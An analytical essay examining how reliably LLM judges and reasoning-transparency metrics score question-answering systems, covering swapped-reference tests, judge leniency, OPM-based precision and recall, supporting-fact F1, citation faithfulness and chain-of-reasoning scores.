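A judge that failed every answer would be 50% accurate, because half of the pairs are correct. GPT-4o came close to this, passing only about one in seven of the true answers and one in seven of those that matched the reference, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its parametric knowledge. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B mostly passed answers that agreed with either. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B passed true answers more often than answers that matched the reference, so they relied more on their parametric knowledge. GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference.

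Lee and colleagues report that accuracy dropped most when the reference and the candidate were both false. With random swaps on SciQ, nine of the 13 judges did worst on this pairing. But with plausible swaps on SciQ, 11 of the 13 did worst when the reference was false and the candidate was true, because they passed answers that contradicted the reference. Qwen-2.5-72B passed 59.2% of these answers. The typical mistake therefore depends on both the judge and how absurd the reference is.

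Plausible swaps caused smaller losses than random ones overall. GPT-4o lost 22.0 points on SciQ with plausible swaps and 48.7 with random ones. Losses were also smaller on PopQA than on SciQ, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the kind of question. Many PopQA questions ask "who", and another person's name is still a sensible answer, whereas SciQ questions ask for precise facts that the models have learned well.

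They also conclude that larger models are no safer. This holds within some families, since Qwen-2.5-32B lost more accuracy on NQ-Open than Qwen-2.5-7B. But they call the problem a fundamental limitation of current judges, which doesn't fit GPT-5's loss of at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap. Reasoning also seems to help some models. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on SciQ with random swaps, while its thinking version lost 13.8. Thinking helped the 4B version much less on that dataset, reducing its loss from 44.3 points to 40.0.

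### What changing the prompt did

Lee and colleagues then tried to make GPT-4o follow the reference by changing its prompt. The standard prompt was the SimpleQA template. The table shows how many points of accuracy GPT-4o lost when a false reference replaced the original, with random swaps first and plausible swaps second:

| Prompt | SciQ | NQ-Open | FreshQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 / 22.0 | 37.3 / 13.0 | 32.8 / 8.4 | 27.1 / 10.9 |
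| "Use only the reference" | 34.1 / 20.2 | 22.5 / 11.2 | 21.5 / 7.4 | 18.5 / 10.4 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 / 26.6 | 33.3 / 15.6 | 28.4 / 9.2 | 25.9 / 12.4 |
| Reason step by step | 66.2 / 17.8 | 40.3 / 8.1 | 35.0 / 2.1 | 15.7 / 2.3 |
| Reason several times and take the majority verdict | 65.4 / 11.8 | 42.7 / 7.1 | 39.6 / 1.9 | 16.7 / 2.0 |

An explicit instruction to use only the reference helped in every column, but the loss on SciQ with random swaps was still 34.1 points. Step-by-step reasoning helped with plausible swaps, but with random swaps it increased the loss on every dataset except PopQA. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the model had overridden the reference. In the Mowgli example, GPT-4o noted that the reference was incorrect and that the candidate repeated the error, and marked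 the answer wrong.

Asking GPT-4o to reason made it worse at following absurd references, although most models trained to reason were better at it. The study doesn't explain the difference. The grading template also mattered. GPT-4o lost 74.3 points on SciQ with random swaps when it used the template from Kamalloo and colleagues' 2023 study, and 48.7 with the SimpleQA template.

### When the dataset is right and the judge is wrong

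A judge that rejects Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy is at least right about the book. The problem is more serious when the reference is true and the judge's parametric knowledge is wrong or out of date. Without a search engine, a judge can't reliably tell these two cases apart, because in both the reference conflicts with what it learned.

Suppose a dataset from late 2024 includes the question "Who is the British prime minister?", with Keir Starmer as the reference. The judge's training text ends in 2023, when Rishi Sunak was prime minister. If the judge relies on that text instead of the reference, it fails a system with up-to-date search that answers "Starmer" and passes an older system that answers "Sunak". The scores then favour systems that share the judge's mistakes, and models trained on similar text are likely to share many of them. A judge that behaves as GPT-4o does when given absurd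 references would fail both systems, wrongly rejecting "Starmer" but not rewarding the outdated answer.

Judges often disagree with a dataset's reference answers. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-5 the questions directly, its answers disagreed with the references on 351 of the 1,000 questions from NQ-Open, 204 from PopQA and 100 from SciQ, and on 115 of the 452 from FreshQA. Such disagreements are not always the model's mistake. For example, when asked for a word that means separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", but the reference is "separationism".

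However, these natural conflicts did less harm than the artificial ones. The researchers took questions that a judge had answered differently from the reference and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, accuracy was almost the same with either reference. The researchers take this as evidence that judges grade reliably when the reference agrees with the model's knowledge, but it also implies that the judges graded about as well when the original reference contradicted their answer. Many of those answers may have been weak guesses that the reference overrode.

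Two other results support this. On FreshQA, judges lost less accuracy on fast-changing facts than on facts that never change, presumably because they had learned the changing ones less firmly. They also lost more when the false reference was a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, than when it was an obscure one. The risk is therefore probably greater from errors a model has learned firmly, such as widespread misconceptions, than from facts it barely knows.

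*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) studied the same conflict, mainly in models that answer questions about a passage. Models told to rely only on the passage did worse when it contradicted their parametric knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages that contradicted its knowledge than on passages that agreed with it. Telling models to ignore the passage and answer from memory didn't work reliably either. Under that instruction, GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. As in the swapped-reference study, the models relied more on their own knowledge when the conflicting text was implausible.

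They also tested GPT-4o as a judge on 50 answers that people had marked. The kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people and 0.90 between the people themselves. If about half of the answers were right, GPT-4o disagreed with the people on roughly five answers and the people disagreed with each other on two or three, so the numbers alone are weak evidence.

In one disagreement, the question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist, and the reference answer was "Yes". The passage supplied to the answering model recommended sandpaper and motor oil, and the model repeated this advice. GPT-4o judged that the answer matched the reference on home treatment but still failed it because the advice was harmful.

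Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models make worse judges in this respect, since GPT-5.2 was so sensitive to conflicts in its own answers. But they tested only GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-5's results in the swapped-reference study are more direct evidence, and they suggest the opposite.

### A tendency to accept

Judges sometimes accept wrong answers even when the rubric and reference are sound. On SciQ, with the original, correct references, Llama-3.1-8B passed 53.5% of the plausible wrong answers and Qwen-2.5-72B passed 30.6%. The references contradicted these answers, and neither model had accepted them when asked about them directly. GPT-4o and GPT-5 passed about 1%.

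Small judges often err toward accepting wrong answers. Laddha and colleagues' three best judges, Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, were right on 89% to 90% of 64,824 verdicts when they replied in a word or two. About 60–65% of their errors were false acceptances, close to the average leniency of 68% across Vaugrante and Hagendorff's 60 judge designs.

A leniency of 60–65% can understate how much more likely a judge is to pass a wrong answer than to fail a right one, because leniency also depends on how many of the answers were wrong. Suppose that 80% of the answers are right and that the judge is wrong on 10% of all answers, with 62% of those errors being false acceptances. It then passes 31% of the wrong answers and fails only about 5% of the right ones.

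Some of these false acceptances may be errors in the labels. A program labeled each answer by extracting its final answer and comparing it with the reference, and it marked the answer wrong if it couldn't extract anything. A judge that correctly passed such an answer would appear to have made a false acceptance. The three judges' scores are unusually close on some datasets, at about 88% on ARC-Easy (school science questions) and 79% on HellaSwag (everyday common sense). Shared label errors would produce this pattern, but so would shared mistakes by the judges.

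Judges sometimes became more accepting when they reasoned for longer. On GSM-Plus, a set of maths word problems, Qwen2.5-3B judged 96.0% of solutions correctly when it gave a quick verdict and 85.5% when it reasoned first. The extra errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. The model followed the plausible steps and accepted the solution, even though the reference showed that the result was wrong.

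The most extreme case of acceptance comes from legal writing. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models sit the exam for members of Poland's appeal body for public procurement disputes. Each model wrote a legal judgment, which the official examiners marked out of 100. GPT-4o marked the same texts with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt:

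| Text written by | Total, examiners | Total, GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions, examiners (of 30) | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

A pass required 50 points, so GPT-4o passed three texts that the examiners failed. It also gave the best and worst texts nearly the same score, while the examiners scored them 29 points apart. There were only three texts, and they were far longer than the answers in a question-answering benchmark. The case still shows that a correct reference in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge will check an answer against it.

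### Length, tone and shared authorship

A judge may also respond to features of an answer unrelated to whether it is right. Lee and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which LLM judges favoured answers that were longer, well formatted, free of phrases such as "I think", or written by the judge's own model or a related one. Fewer studies have measured these effects directly in question answering with a reference. A reference should limit the effects, because the judge can check the answer against it.

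The effect of answer length depends on the rubric. The GPT-3.5 judge in the EVOUNA study became less accurate as answers grew longer, and most of its errors were false rejections. A rubric that accepts any matching part gives longer answers more chances to pass. In Ibrahim and colleagues' results, each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower. Longer replies may have been better, or they may have been more likely to include something that matched, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

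A polished, confident style can mislead people as well as models. The Polish examiners said the judgments looked formally correct at first glance, and they found the faults only on closer reading. GPT-4o's marks for style and language were close to theirs for two of the three texts, and the marks diverged most on legal substance. Style doesn't explain everything, though, because GPT-4o gave 85 to Bielik's text, which the examiners found too terse to understand.

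Other models' arguments can also persuade a judge. Laddha and colleagues had three copies of Qwen3-4B debate each verdict. When the copies initially disagreed, incorrect arguments from the others swayed the copy that was right 35–40% of the time. Accuracy after debate was 87.0%, slightly below the 87.8% for one copy alone.

The evidence is thinnest on whether judges favour text written by their own model or a related one. GPT-4o gave 88 to the legal text by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, and 90 to the one by Claude. That shows no favouritism, but it is only one comparison. In the swapped-reference study, GPT-4o had written all the candidate sentences, yet as a judge it rejected 86% of those that matched a false reference on SciQ with random swaps. Any preference for its own writing was too weak to outweigh the conflict with its stored knowledge. A proper test would need answers of equal quality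 from several models, graded by judges from each model's family.

### Following the reference and tracking the truth

One objection to the swapped-reference test is that a good judge should not follow a false reference. Datasets do contain faulty references, and Feng and colleagues' check of EVOUNA suggests that many answers labelled incorrect are factually right. A judge that always follows the reference would reject all of those answers, while one with good parametric knowledge could accept some of them.

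Lee and colleagues answer that a judge should apply the reference it receives, however strange that reference looks. This is reasonable if the score is meant to measure agreement with the reference. Some datasets contain deliberately counterfactual answers, and a judge that corrects them makes the test useless. Their answer is less convincing if readers take the score as a measure of truth. GPT-5, the best judge in the study, passed 98.8% of the false answers that matched a false reference on SciQ. If a dataset mistakenly gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, such a judge would reject the correct answer, Shere Khan, from every system.

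Ignoring the reference also doesn't make a judge good at finding faulty references. The judge would have to pass right answers that the reference contradicts. GPT-4o passed only 14.5% of these answers on SciQ with random swaps, so its resistance to false references mostly produced more failures. Qwen-2.5-72B passed 76.9% of them, but it also passed 30.6% of the plausible wrong answers when the reference was correct, so neither judge would be much use for correcting a dataset.

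Sun and colleagues conclude that making a model follow the supplied text and letting it rely only on its own knowledge can both do harm, and that the right balance depends on the task. One way to avoid choosing when grading is to ask the judge for separate verdicts on whether the candidate agrees with the reference and whether it is true. If the verdicts differ, either the reference or the judge is wrong, and a person can look up the fact.

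## What do reasoning-transparency precision and recall measure?

An LLM judge's verdict does not show which steps an answer depends on. Kang and colleagues tried to measure this by counting how many of the right steps, taken from a formal model of the subject, an answer names. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing what that model contains.

### From rule of thumb to principle

Object-Process Methodology (OPM) describes a system in terms of objects, which are things that exist, and processes, which change them. A process often takes an object from one *state* to another. Kang and colleagues call objects, processes and states *OPM elements*. Dov Dori, a co-author of the study, developed the method, and its current international standard is ISO's *Automation systems and integration — Object-Process Methodology* (2024).

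In the study's example, the main object is the heuristic. The top-level diagram has one process, Heuristic-to-Principle Evolving, which changes the heuristic from the state "rule of thumb" to the state "principle". A more detailed diagram breaks this process into eight smaller ones, shown in order. Seven of them each change the heuristic's state, and the other, Project Selecting, supplies the projects on which engineers test it. Every diagram also has a written form in restricted English, with sentences such as "Consensus Building changes Heuristic from theoretically backed to principle." The language model in the experiment used these sentences, not the diagrams.

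The plain-text version has seven numbered steps with headings, which line up with the processes like this:

| Process in the formal model | State it leads to | Heading in the plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Observing | rule of thumb | Initial observation |
| Documenting & Sharing | documented & shared | Documentation and sharing |
| Testing & Refining | tested & refined | Testing and refinement |
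| Pattern Emerging & Recognizing | pattern recognized | Pattern recognition |
| Effectiveness Validating | effectiveness validated | Formal studies |
| Theoretical Backing | theoretically backed | Theoretical backing |
| Consensus Building | principle | Consensus building |

Only the last two steps have the same name in both versions. Even there the match is imperfect, because the formal model's sentences use the dataset's spelling "Theoretical Baking".

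### The formulas and the experiment

To score an answer, one lists the OPM elements that it names and the OPM elements that the reference names. Then:

- transparency precision = elements in both lists ÷ elements in the candidate
- transparency recall = elements in both lists ÷ elements in the reference
- transparency F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

These are the token-overlap formulas with a different unit. The lists are sets, so repeated names count once and order doesn't matter. An answer with the right processes in reverse order scores 1 on all three, and so does an answer that attaches every process to the wrong state. The swapped population figures went undetected for the same reason.

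Kang and colleagues put each of their 50 questions to the same language model twice. The OPM system had the formal model's sentences in its prompt, and the plain-text system had the seven-step text. Otherwise the prompts were the same. Both contained five example questions with answers, and both told the model to use precise terminology and to name processes, objects and states explicitly. The paper gives the language model as GPT-4o but adds the version label of o1-preview, a different OpenAI model, so it is unclear which of the two answered. The average scores were:

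| Score | OPM system | Plain-text system | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency precision | 0.917 | 0.759 | 0.015 |
| Transparency recall | 0.953 | 0.455 | below 0.001 |
| Transparency F1 | 0.922 | 0.546 | below 0.001 |

The P-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two systems did not differ. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, especially for recall. Whether the gap reflects a difference in transparency depends on how the elements were matched.

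### One question, four ways to count

Kang and colleagues illustrate the scores with a question about which processes take a heuristic from "documented & shared" to "theoretically backed". The reference contains four: Testing & Refining, Pattern Emerging & Recognizing, Effectiveness Validating and Theoretical Backing. The OPM system returned the same four, so if only processes count, its precision, recall and F1 are all 1.

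The plain-text system named Testing & Refinement, Pattern Recognition, Formal Studies and Theoretical Backing. Kang and colleagues credit only Theoretical Backing. Precision is 1/4 = 0.25 because one of the answer's four processes is in the reference, and recall is also 0.25 because one of the reference's four processes is in the answer.

A person who matched the processes by meaning would give this answer full marks. "Testing & Refinement" and "Pattern Recognition" are the same steps as in the reference. "Formal Studies" pairs with "Effectiveness Validating" because, in the source text, researchers conduct formal studies to validate the heuristic's effectiveness. Three of the ten references that Kang and colleagues print use the name "Formal Studying" for this step, a name absent from the formal model they gave the system.

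The score also depends on whether states count and on what happens to names that the formal model does not contain. The reference has four processes and two states:

| What counts | Elements in the plain-text answer | Shared | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processes, exact names | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Processes and states, exact names | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
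| The same, ignoring names outside the formal model | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Processes, by meaning | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two states that raise the score in the second row, "documented & shared" and "theoretically backed", are in the question. An answer that only repeated them, without naming a process, would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/6, or 0.33.

The third row is probably closest to how the study computed its averages. Kang and colleagues print transparency scores for 20 other answers, ten from each system. All 20 match what a program would produce if it searched each answer for a fixed list of process and state names, in the dataset's own spelling, and ignored everything else. The two names for the pattern-recognition step seem to be missing from the list, since they neither raise nor lower an answer's score. One plain-text answer has "Theoretical Backing"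 and gets no credit for it, because the reference has "Theoretical Baking". Another has "documented and shared", which does not match "documented & shared".

Under such a rule, a paraphrase lowers recall but not precision, because the program does not recognise it as an element. That fits the averages, where the plain-text system is 50 points behind on recall and 16 points behind on precision. The spread of its precision scores also fits. Their standard deviation is 0.417, and the maximum for numbers between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.759 is about 0.43, reached only if every number is 0 or 1. So nearly all the plain-text answers had a precision close to 0 or 1. About a quarter were near 0, probably largely because they contained no listed name.

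### Naming the steps and showing the reasoning

The references use the formal model's vocabulary, and only the OPM system had that vocabulary in full. The plain-text system saw parts of it in the questions and perhaps in the five examples. Its low recall therefore reflects both steps it left out and steps it named differently, and the averages do not separate the two. A third system, given the plain text and a list of the official names, would have helped tell them apart. If its recall had come close to 0.95, the vocabulary would explain most of the gap.

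Kang and colleagues also had a language model convert the plain text into OPM sentences, the first stage of their proposed method, but for the question-answering experiment they used a formal model they had built themselves. The automatic version has nine steps, with names such as "Refining", "Formal Studying" and "Connecting", and only Consensus Building has the same name in both. A system that answered faithfully from the automatic version would have scored badly against these references because most of the step names differ, although both models describe the same sequence of events.

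The scores can also penalise an answer for showing more of the route. When describing the route from "effectiveness validated" to "principle", the OPM system correctly included the intermediate state, "theoretically backed", which is the kind of detail a transparent answer should contain. The reference omits that state, so the answer's precision was 4/5 = 0.8.

A more basic limit is that the scores compare final answers, although Kang and colleagues describe them as measuring how faithfully a system's reasoning follows the formal model. The prompt asked for a concise answer, and the calculation doesn't use the model's working. Most of the printed questions ask how the heuristic gets from one state to another, or which processes take it there, so the processes are the answer. For these questions, transparency recall measures how complete the answer is, much as the study's loose accuracy does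 using tokens, a smaller unit. By contrast, "Brown 11, Dartmouth 3, Cornell 62, Columbia 103" is a complete answer to a FanOutQA question but doesn't show how the system found the four universities.

There is a reasonable case for exact names. Kang and colleagues argue that a user can find each process named by the OPM system in the diagram and follow the heuristic from state to state. Someone who reads "Formal Studies" has to work out that it means the box labelled "Effectiveness Validating", which could take time or go wrong in a model with hundreds of boxes. Where engineers have agreed on a vocabulary, an answer that uses it is more useful than an equally correct paraphrase. The scores do measure whether an answer uses the model's vocabulary, so a name such as "agreement with the model's terms" would describe them better.

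The same argument does not support the further claim that readers cannot check the plain-text system's answers in this way. "Testing & Refinement", "Pattern Recognition", "Formal Studies" and "Theoretical Backing" match the headings of steps 3 to 6 in the text it received, apart from an ampersand. A reader can trace them to their source as easily as the OPM system's answer. Each system used the terms of its own source, and the references happen to use the terms of one of those sources.

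### Scoring the evidence behind an answer

Systems can avoid the naming problem by pointing to items that already have identifiers, such as numbered sentences. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions, most of which need facts from two Wikipedia articles. The crowd workers who wrote the questions also marked the sentences needed to answer them, called *supporting facts*. A system returns an answer and a set of sentences, and supporting-fact F1 compares that set with the marked one.

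One question is about the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". The answer is Malfunkshun, and the supporting facts are sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 of the eight shown. If a system picks sentences 1, 2, 7 and 8, three of its four picks are correct, so precision is 0.75. It finds three of the five supporting facts, so recall is 0.6, and F1 is 0.67.

Yang and colleagues also defined a joint F1, which multiplies the answer's token precision by the supporting-fact precision, does the same for recall, and computes F1 from the two products. If the system answers "Malfunkshun", joint F1 stays at 0.67. If it answers "the band Malfunkshun", the answer's precision falls to 0.5, joint precision to 0.375 and joint F1 to 0.46. One harmless extra word lowers the score by 21 points, so joint F1 has the same faults as word overlap.

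People disagree about which sentences are necessary. Yang and colleagues had other workers redo 1,000 questions and compared the original worker's response with the closest of the new ones. The answer F1 was 91.4% and the joint F1 was 82.6%, but the answer and sentences both matched exactly in only 52.3% of cases. A single marked set is therefore one of several acceptable explanations, and a system that picks a different sufficient set loses points.

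An explanation can also have a high supporting-fact score and still be useless to the reader. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) describes a system that gave the right answer and one of two relevant sentences. Its explanation F1 was 0.5, but the missing sentence contained the answer, so a user could not have checked the answer. Conversely, if a system gives a wrong answer and the sentence that misled it, the explanation scores 0 against the marked facts, even though it would let a user spot the mistake.

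They then gave 40 people 25 questions each, with answers and explanations from one of three systems or from the dataset itself, and asked whether each answer was correct. People made 10.79% more correct judgements with one of the new systems than with the older baseline, although the new system's joint F1 was lower (49.7% against 52.5%). The higher a system's answer F1, the more often people accepted its wrong answers, and a good score should do the opposite. However, two unrelated rankings of three systems match one time in six, so this pattern is weak evidence on its own.

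Attribution scores don't use the marked set. Golany, Galgani and colleagues (2024) tested models that answer questions about meeting transcripts and cite supporting passages in *Efficient Data Generation for Source-grounded Information-seeking Dialogs*. They define recall as the share of the answer's sentences that the cited passages fully support, and precision as the share of cited passages that support something in the answer. Both depend on meaning and need no reference answer. If the plain-text system had cited steps 3 to 6 of its source for the question about the four processes, it would have scored 1 on both.

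Somebody still has to decide what counts as support. Golany and colleagues had people judge 100 answers per model and also used an automatic classifier:

| Model | Recall, people | Precision, people | F1, people | F1, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongT5, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Gemini Ultra | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Gemini Pro, fine-tuned | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

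Nearly every passage that Gemini Ultra cited was relevant, but four-fifths of its sentences lacked full support. The classifier ranked Gemini Pro above the fine-tuned LongT5, while people rated LongT5 twice as high. The classifier dates from 2023, and a current LLM would probably judge support better.

A system can also cite the right source without relying on it. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, report citation precision and citation faithfulness for systems that answered scientific questions from ten supplied documents. Citation precision is the share of cited documents that the organisers had labelled relevant. Citation faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the cited documents support, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 scored 0.904 on precision and 0.417 on faithfulness, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.000 and 0.528. A smaller model with a filter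 that removed unsupported citations scored 0.692 and 0.758.

Michaels and Johnson conclude that the two large models identified the right documents and then answered mostly from parametric knowledge. The evidence comes from 47 questions scored by one judge that nobody had checked against people, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but judging errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap of almost 50 points. Transparency precision resembles citation precision in that an answer can name the right elements whether or not they helped produce it.

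### Scoring a chain of steps

Neither supporting facts nor attributions show whether the steps connect. Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, address this with a method called LogicScore. An LLM splits a long answer into single statements and notes which two things each statement links. The search then starts from the correct answer and works backwards through statements that share a person, place or thing, until it reaches something in the question. Three scores follow:

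- completeness = 1 if the search finds such a path, and 0 otherwise
- essentiality = statements on the path ÷ all statements, or 0 if there is no path
- determinateness = 1 if an LLM that sees only the question and the long answer arrives at the same short answer as the system, and 0 otherwise

Their example question is who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. In simplified form, the system's answer has four statements: Steve Stevens played the guitar, he released an album called *Atomic Playboys*, Warner Bros. Records is in Burbank, and Warner Bros. Records belongs to Warner Music Group. The final answer, Warner Music Group, is right, and each statement has a source. But no statement links Stevens to Warner Bros. Records, so completeness and essentiality are both 0. If the answer also stated that Stevens recorded for Warner Bros. Records, completeness would be 1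 and the path would use three of the five statements, for an essentiality of 0.6.

LogicScore needs the correct answer but no reference reasoning, so it does not penalize a system for taking a different valid route. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.1% on determinateness and 59.2% on completeness. Another LLM could almost always recover Gemini's short answer, but the search found no full path in about two cases out of five. Some of those answers were presumably wrong, because the search starts from the correct answer and a coherent argument for a wrong one normally scores 0.

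Essentiality is also hard to interpret alone, because a low score can come from missing paths or from statements off the path. Dividing it by completeness gives the average share of useful statements in the answers that had a path. On MuSiQue, this is 0.39 ÷ 0.59 = 0.66 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.27 ÷ 0.60 = 0.45 for GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 included a larger share of statements off the path in those answers.

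On 100 sampled answers, Yan and colleagues found that LogicScore agreed with people better than an LLM asked directly for the same judgements. For completeness on MuSiQue, LogicScore's overlap with human marks was 91%, against 84% for the LLM. But the search checks only that neighbouring statements share something, so "Stevens turned down Warner Bros. Records" would complete the path just as well as "Stevens recorded for Warner Bros. Records".

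The other approach is to have an LLM read the reasoning. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rate the step-by-step reasoning that models write before their answers. It gave each trace 1 to 5 points for faithfulness, coherence (whether the steps follow), utility (whether they help to solve the problem) and factuality (whether they stick to the facts given). The score subtracts 1 from each rating, divides by 4 and averages the results, so ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 3 give 0.75. The researchers sampled 16 traces per problem but averaged only over the 10% the model produced with the most confidence, reasoning that a deployed system would tend to show these.

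Two models that each solved 63.6% of a set of maths problems differed by 16.5 points out of 100 on this score. Unlike the transparency scores, it uses the working as well as the result, and it needs no list of correct steps, but it depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were within one point of human ratings 78% of the time, compared with 52% for two people choosing from five ratings at random. The ratings for faithfulness, coherence and utility were also highly correlated (0.90 to 0.98), so the four dimensions measure only about two distinct things.

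"Faithfulness" is a misleading label here. Pathak and colleagues define it as internal consistency without hidden shortcuts, but their judge is given only the text. If a model reached its answer another way and then wrote a consistent justification, the judge could not detect this.

### Stated reasoning and actual reasoning

Testing whether a model used the steps it states requires an intervention, such as changing its input and checking whether its answer changes. Schuff and colleagues did this with a fact-removal score. They deleted up to four of the sentences in a system's explanation, ran the system again and recorded how often the answer changed. Then they did the same with sentences outside the explanation. The score is the first rate divided by one plus the second. For the baseline system the rates were 77.1% and 16.4%, which gives 0.771 ÷ 1.164 = 0.66. About one answer in six therefore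 depended on sentences that the explanation left out. The same test would suit the heuristic questions. One could delete every mention of Theoretical Backing from the formal model and ask again how the heuristic becomes a principle. If the answer still included theoretical backing, the model must have got it from somewhere else, such as the example answers or its parametric knowledge, and its transparency scores would be just as high. The deletion has to be thorough, because an unchanged answer is harder to interpret when the prompt contains the same fact twice.

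## What do the metrics say about the same answers and the same systems?

One answer can get the top score on one metric and the bottom score on another. Kang and colleagues print every score for ten answers from each of their two systems, and the plain-text system's second answer gets 1 from the judge and 0 on all three transparency scores. The table shows it with three of the system's other answers, under the numbers they have in the paper:

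| Answer | Loose accuracy | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | Judge | Transparency recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: explains the link between two steps but names no states | 0.417 | 0.364 | 0.370 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 2: paraphrases the steps | 0.286 | 0.421 | 0.428 | 1 | 0 |
| 3: leaves out one of two processes | 0.778 | 0.560 | 0.424 | 1 | 0.750 |
| 7: gives both processes | 0.889 | 0.615 | 0.448 | 1 | 0.750 |

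Answer 2 responds to a question about how a heuristic gains theoretical backing before it becomes a principle. It mentions formal studies that validate the heuristic and a connection to underlying theories, which are steps 5 and 6 of the text in its prompt. Most people would probably accept it, as the judge did. The answer gets credit for six of the reference's 21 distinct words after cleaning, which gives 0.286. Evidently "validate" does not match "validated", and "studies" does not match "Studying". ROUGE-1 is higher, at 0.421, which fits a scorer that strips word endings before comparing. It counts eight shared words, with 23 words in the reference (counting repeats) and 15 in the answer, so the score is 2 × 8 ÷ 38.

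The OPM system's answer to the same question skips the formal studies and starts with the heuristic already validated. It gets 1 on all three transparency scores because the reference's name for the missing step, "Formal Studying", does not seem to be on the scorer's list of names. The answer that includes the step scores 0 for the same reason.

Answers 3 and 7 respond to essentially the same question, how a heuristic gets from "effectiveness validated" to "principle". Each reference has nine words after cleaning. For answer 7 they are "heuristic", "transition", "effectiveness", "validate", "principle", "theoretical", "baking", "consensus" and "building". Answer 7 names both processes and misses only "baking", the reference's misspelling of "backing", so its loose accuracy is 8/9 (0.889). Answer 3 leaves out theoretical backing and so misses two words, for a score of 7/9 (0.778). The misprint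 in the dataset therefore lowers the score half as much as leaving out one of the two processes that the question asked for.

Answers 3 and 7 have the same transparency recall because each gets credit for three of the reference's four elements, which are two states and two processes. Correcting the misprint would raise answer 7's loose accuracy and transparency recall to 1 and its ROUGE-1 to 0.69, but would not change answer 3's scores.

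The judge gives both answers a score of 1. Under FanOutQA's options an incomplete answer scores 0, so answer 3 is a false acceptance by those rules. Yet answer 1 is the only one of the 20 printed answers that the judge rejects. The question is how testing a heuristic relates to recognising patterns. The answer accurately explains that testing supplies the results from which patterns emerge, whereas the reference lists the change of state that each process causes. BLEURT does not help distinguish these cases, because its scores for the paraphrase, the incomplete answer and the complete one are within 0.024 of each other.

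The metrics disagree for a different reason, answer length, on question 4, which asks how the whole process relates to the heuristic's states. Both systems' answers contain 17 of the reference's 19 distinct words, so both get 0.895 on loose accuracy, and the judge passes both. One of the two missing words is "priniciple", a misspelling in the question and the reference that both systems corrected. But the plain-text answer, at 74 words, gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.493, while the OPM answer, at 35 words, gets 0.756. The extra words in the plain-text answer mostly name the process behind each state, which a reader might well want.

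### Better answers or shared vocabulary?

The averages over all 50 questions favour the OPM system on every metric, though not by the same margin:

| Score | OPM system | Plain-text system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose accuracy | 0.858 | 0.638 | 0.220 |
| Strict accuracy | 0.806 | 0.530 | 0.276 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.772 | 0.558 | 0.214 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.607 | 0.373 | 0.234 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.715 | 0.504 | 0.211 |
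| BLEURT | 0.596 | 0.474 | 0.122 |
| Judge | 0.920 | 0.800 | 0.120 |

The P-value is below 0.001 in every row except the last, the judge's, where it is 0.086. The judge scores each answer 0 or 1, so its averages mean it passed 46 of 50 answers from one system and 40 of 50 from the other. That difference is hard to tell from luck, since chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in twelve. This doesn't show that the two systems are equally good.

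One reading is that the OPM system gives better answers because its prompt has a separate sentence for each change of state, which leaves the model less to work out. The printed answers give this some support. The plain-text system leaves out theoretical backing in answer 3, and it lists "Initial Observation" three times among the processes that move a heuristic on from "rule of thumb". In both versions of the source, initial observation is how the rule of thumb arises. The OPM system makes the same mistake once. The judge passed all four of these answers, so its gap of 0.120 may be too small.

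The OPM system may instead score higher because it uses the formal model's words, as the references do. In nine of the ten printed pairs, the judge passed both answers, yet the OPM system's loose accuracy averages 0.909 and the plain-text system's 0.696. This overlap gap of 0.213 is almost as large as the gap over the whole dataset.

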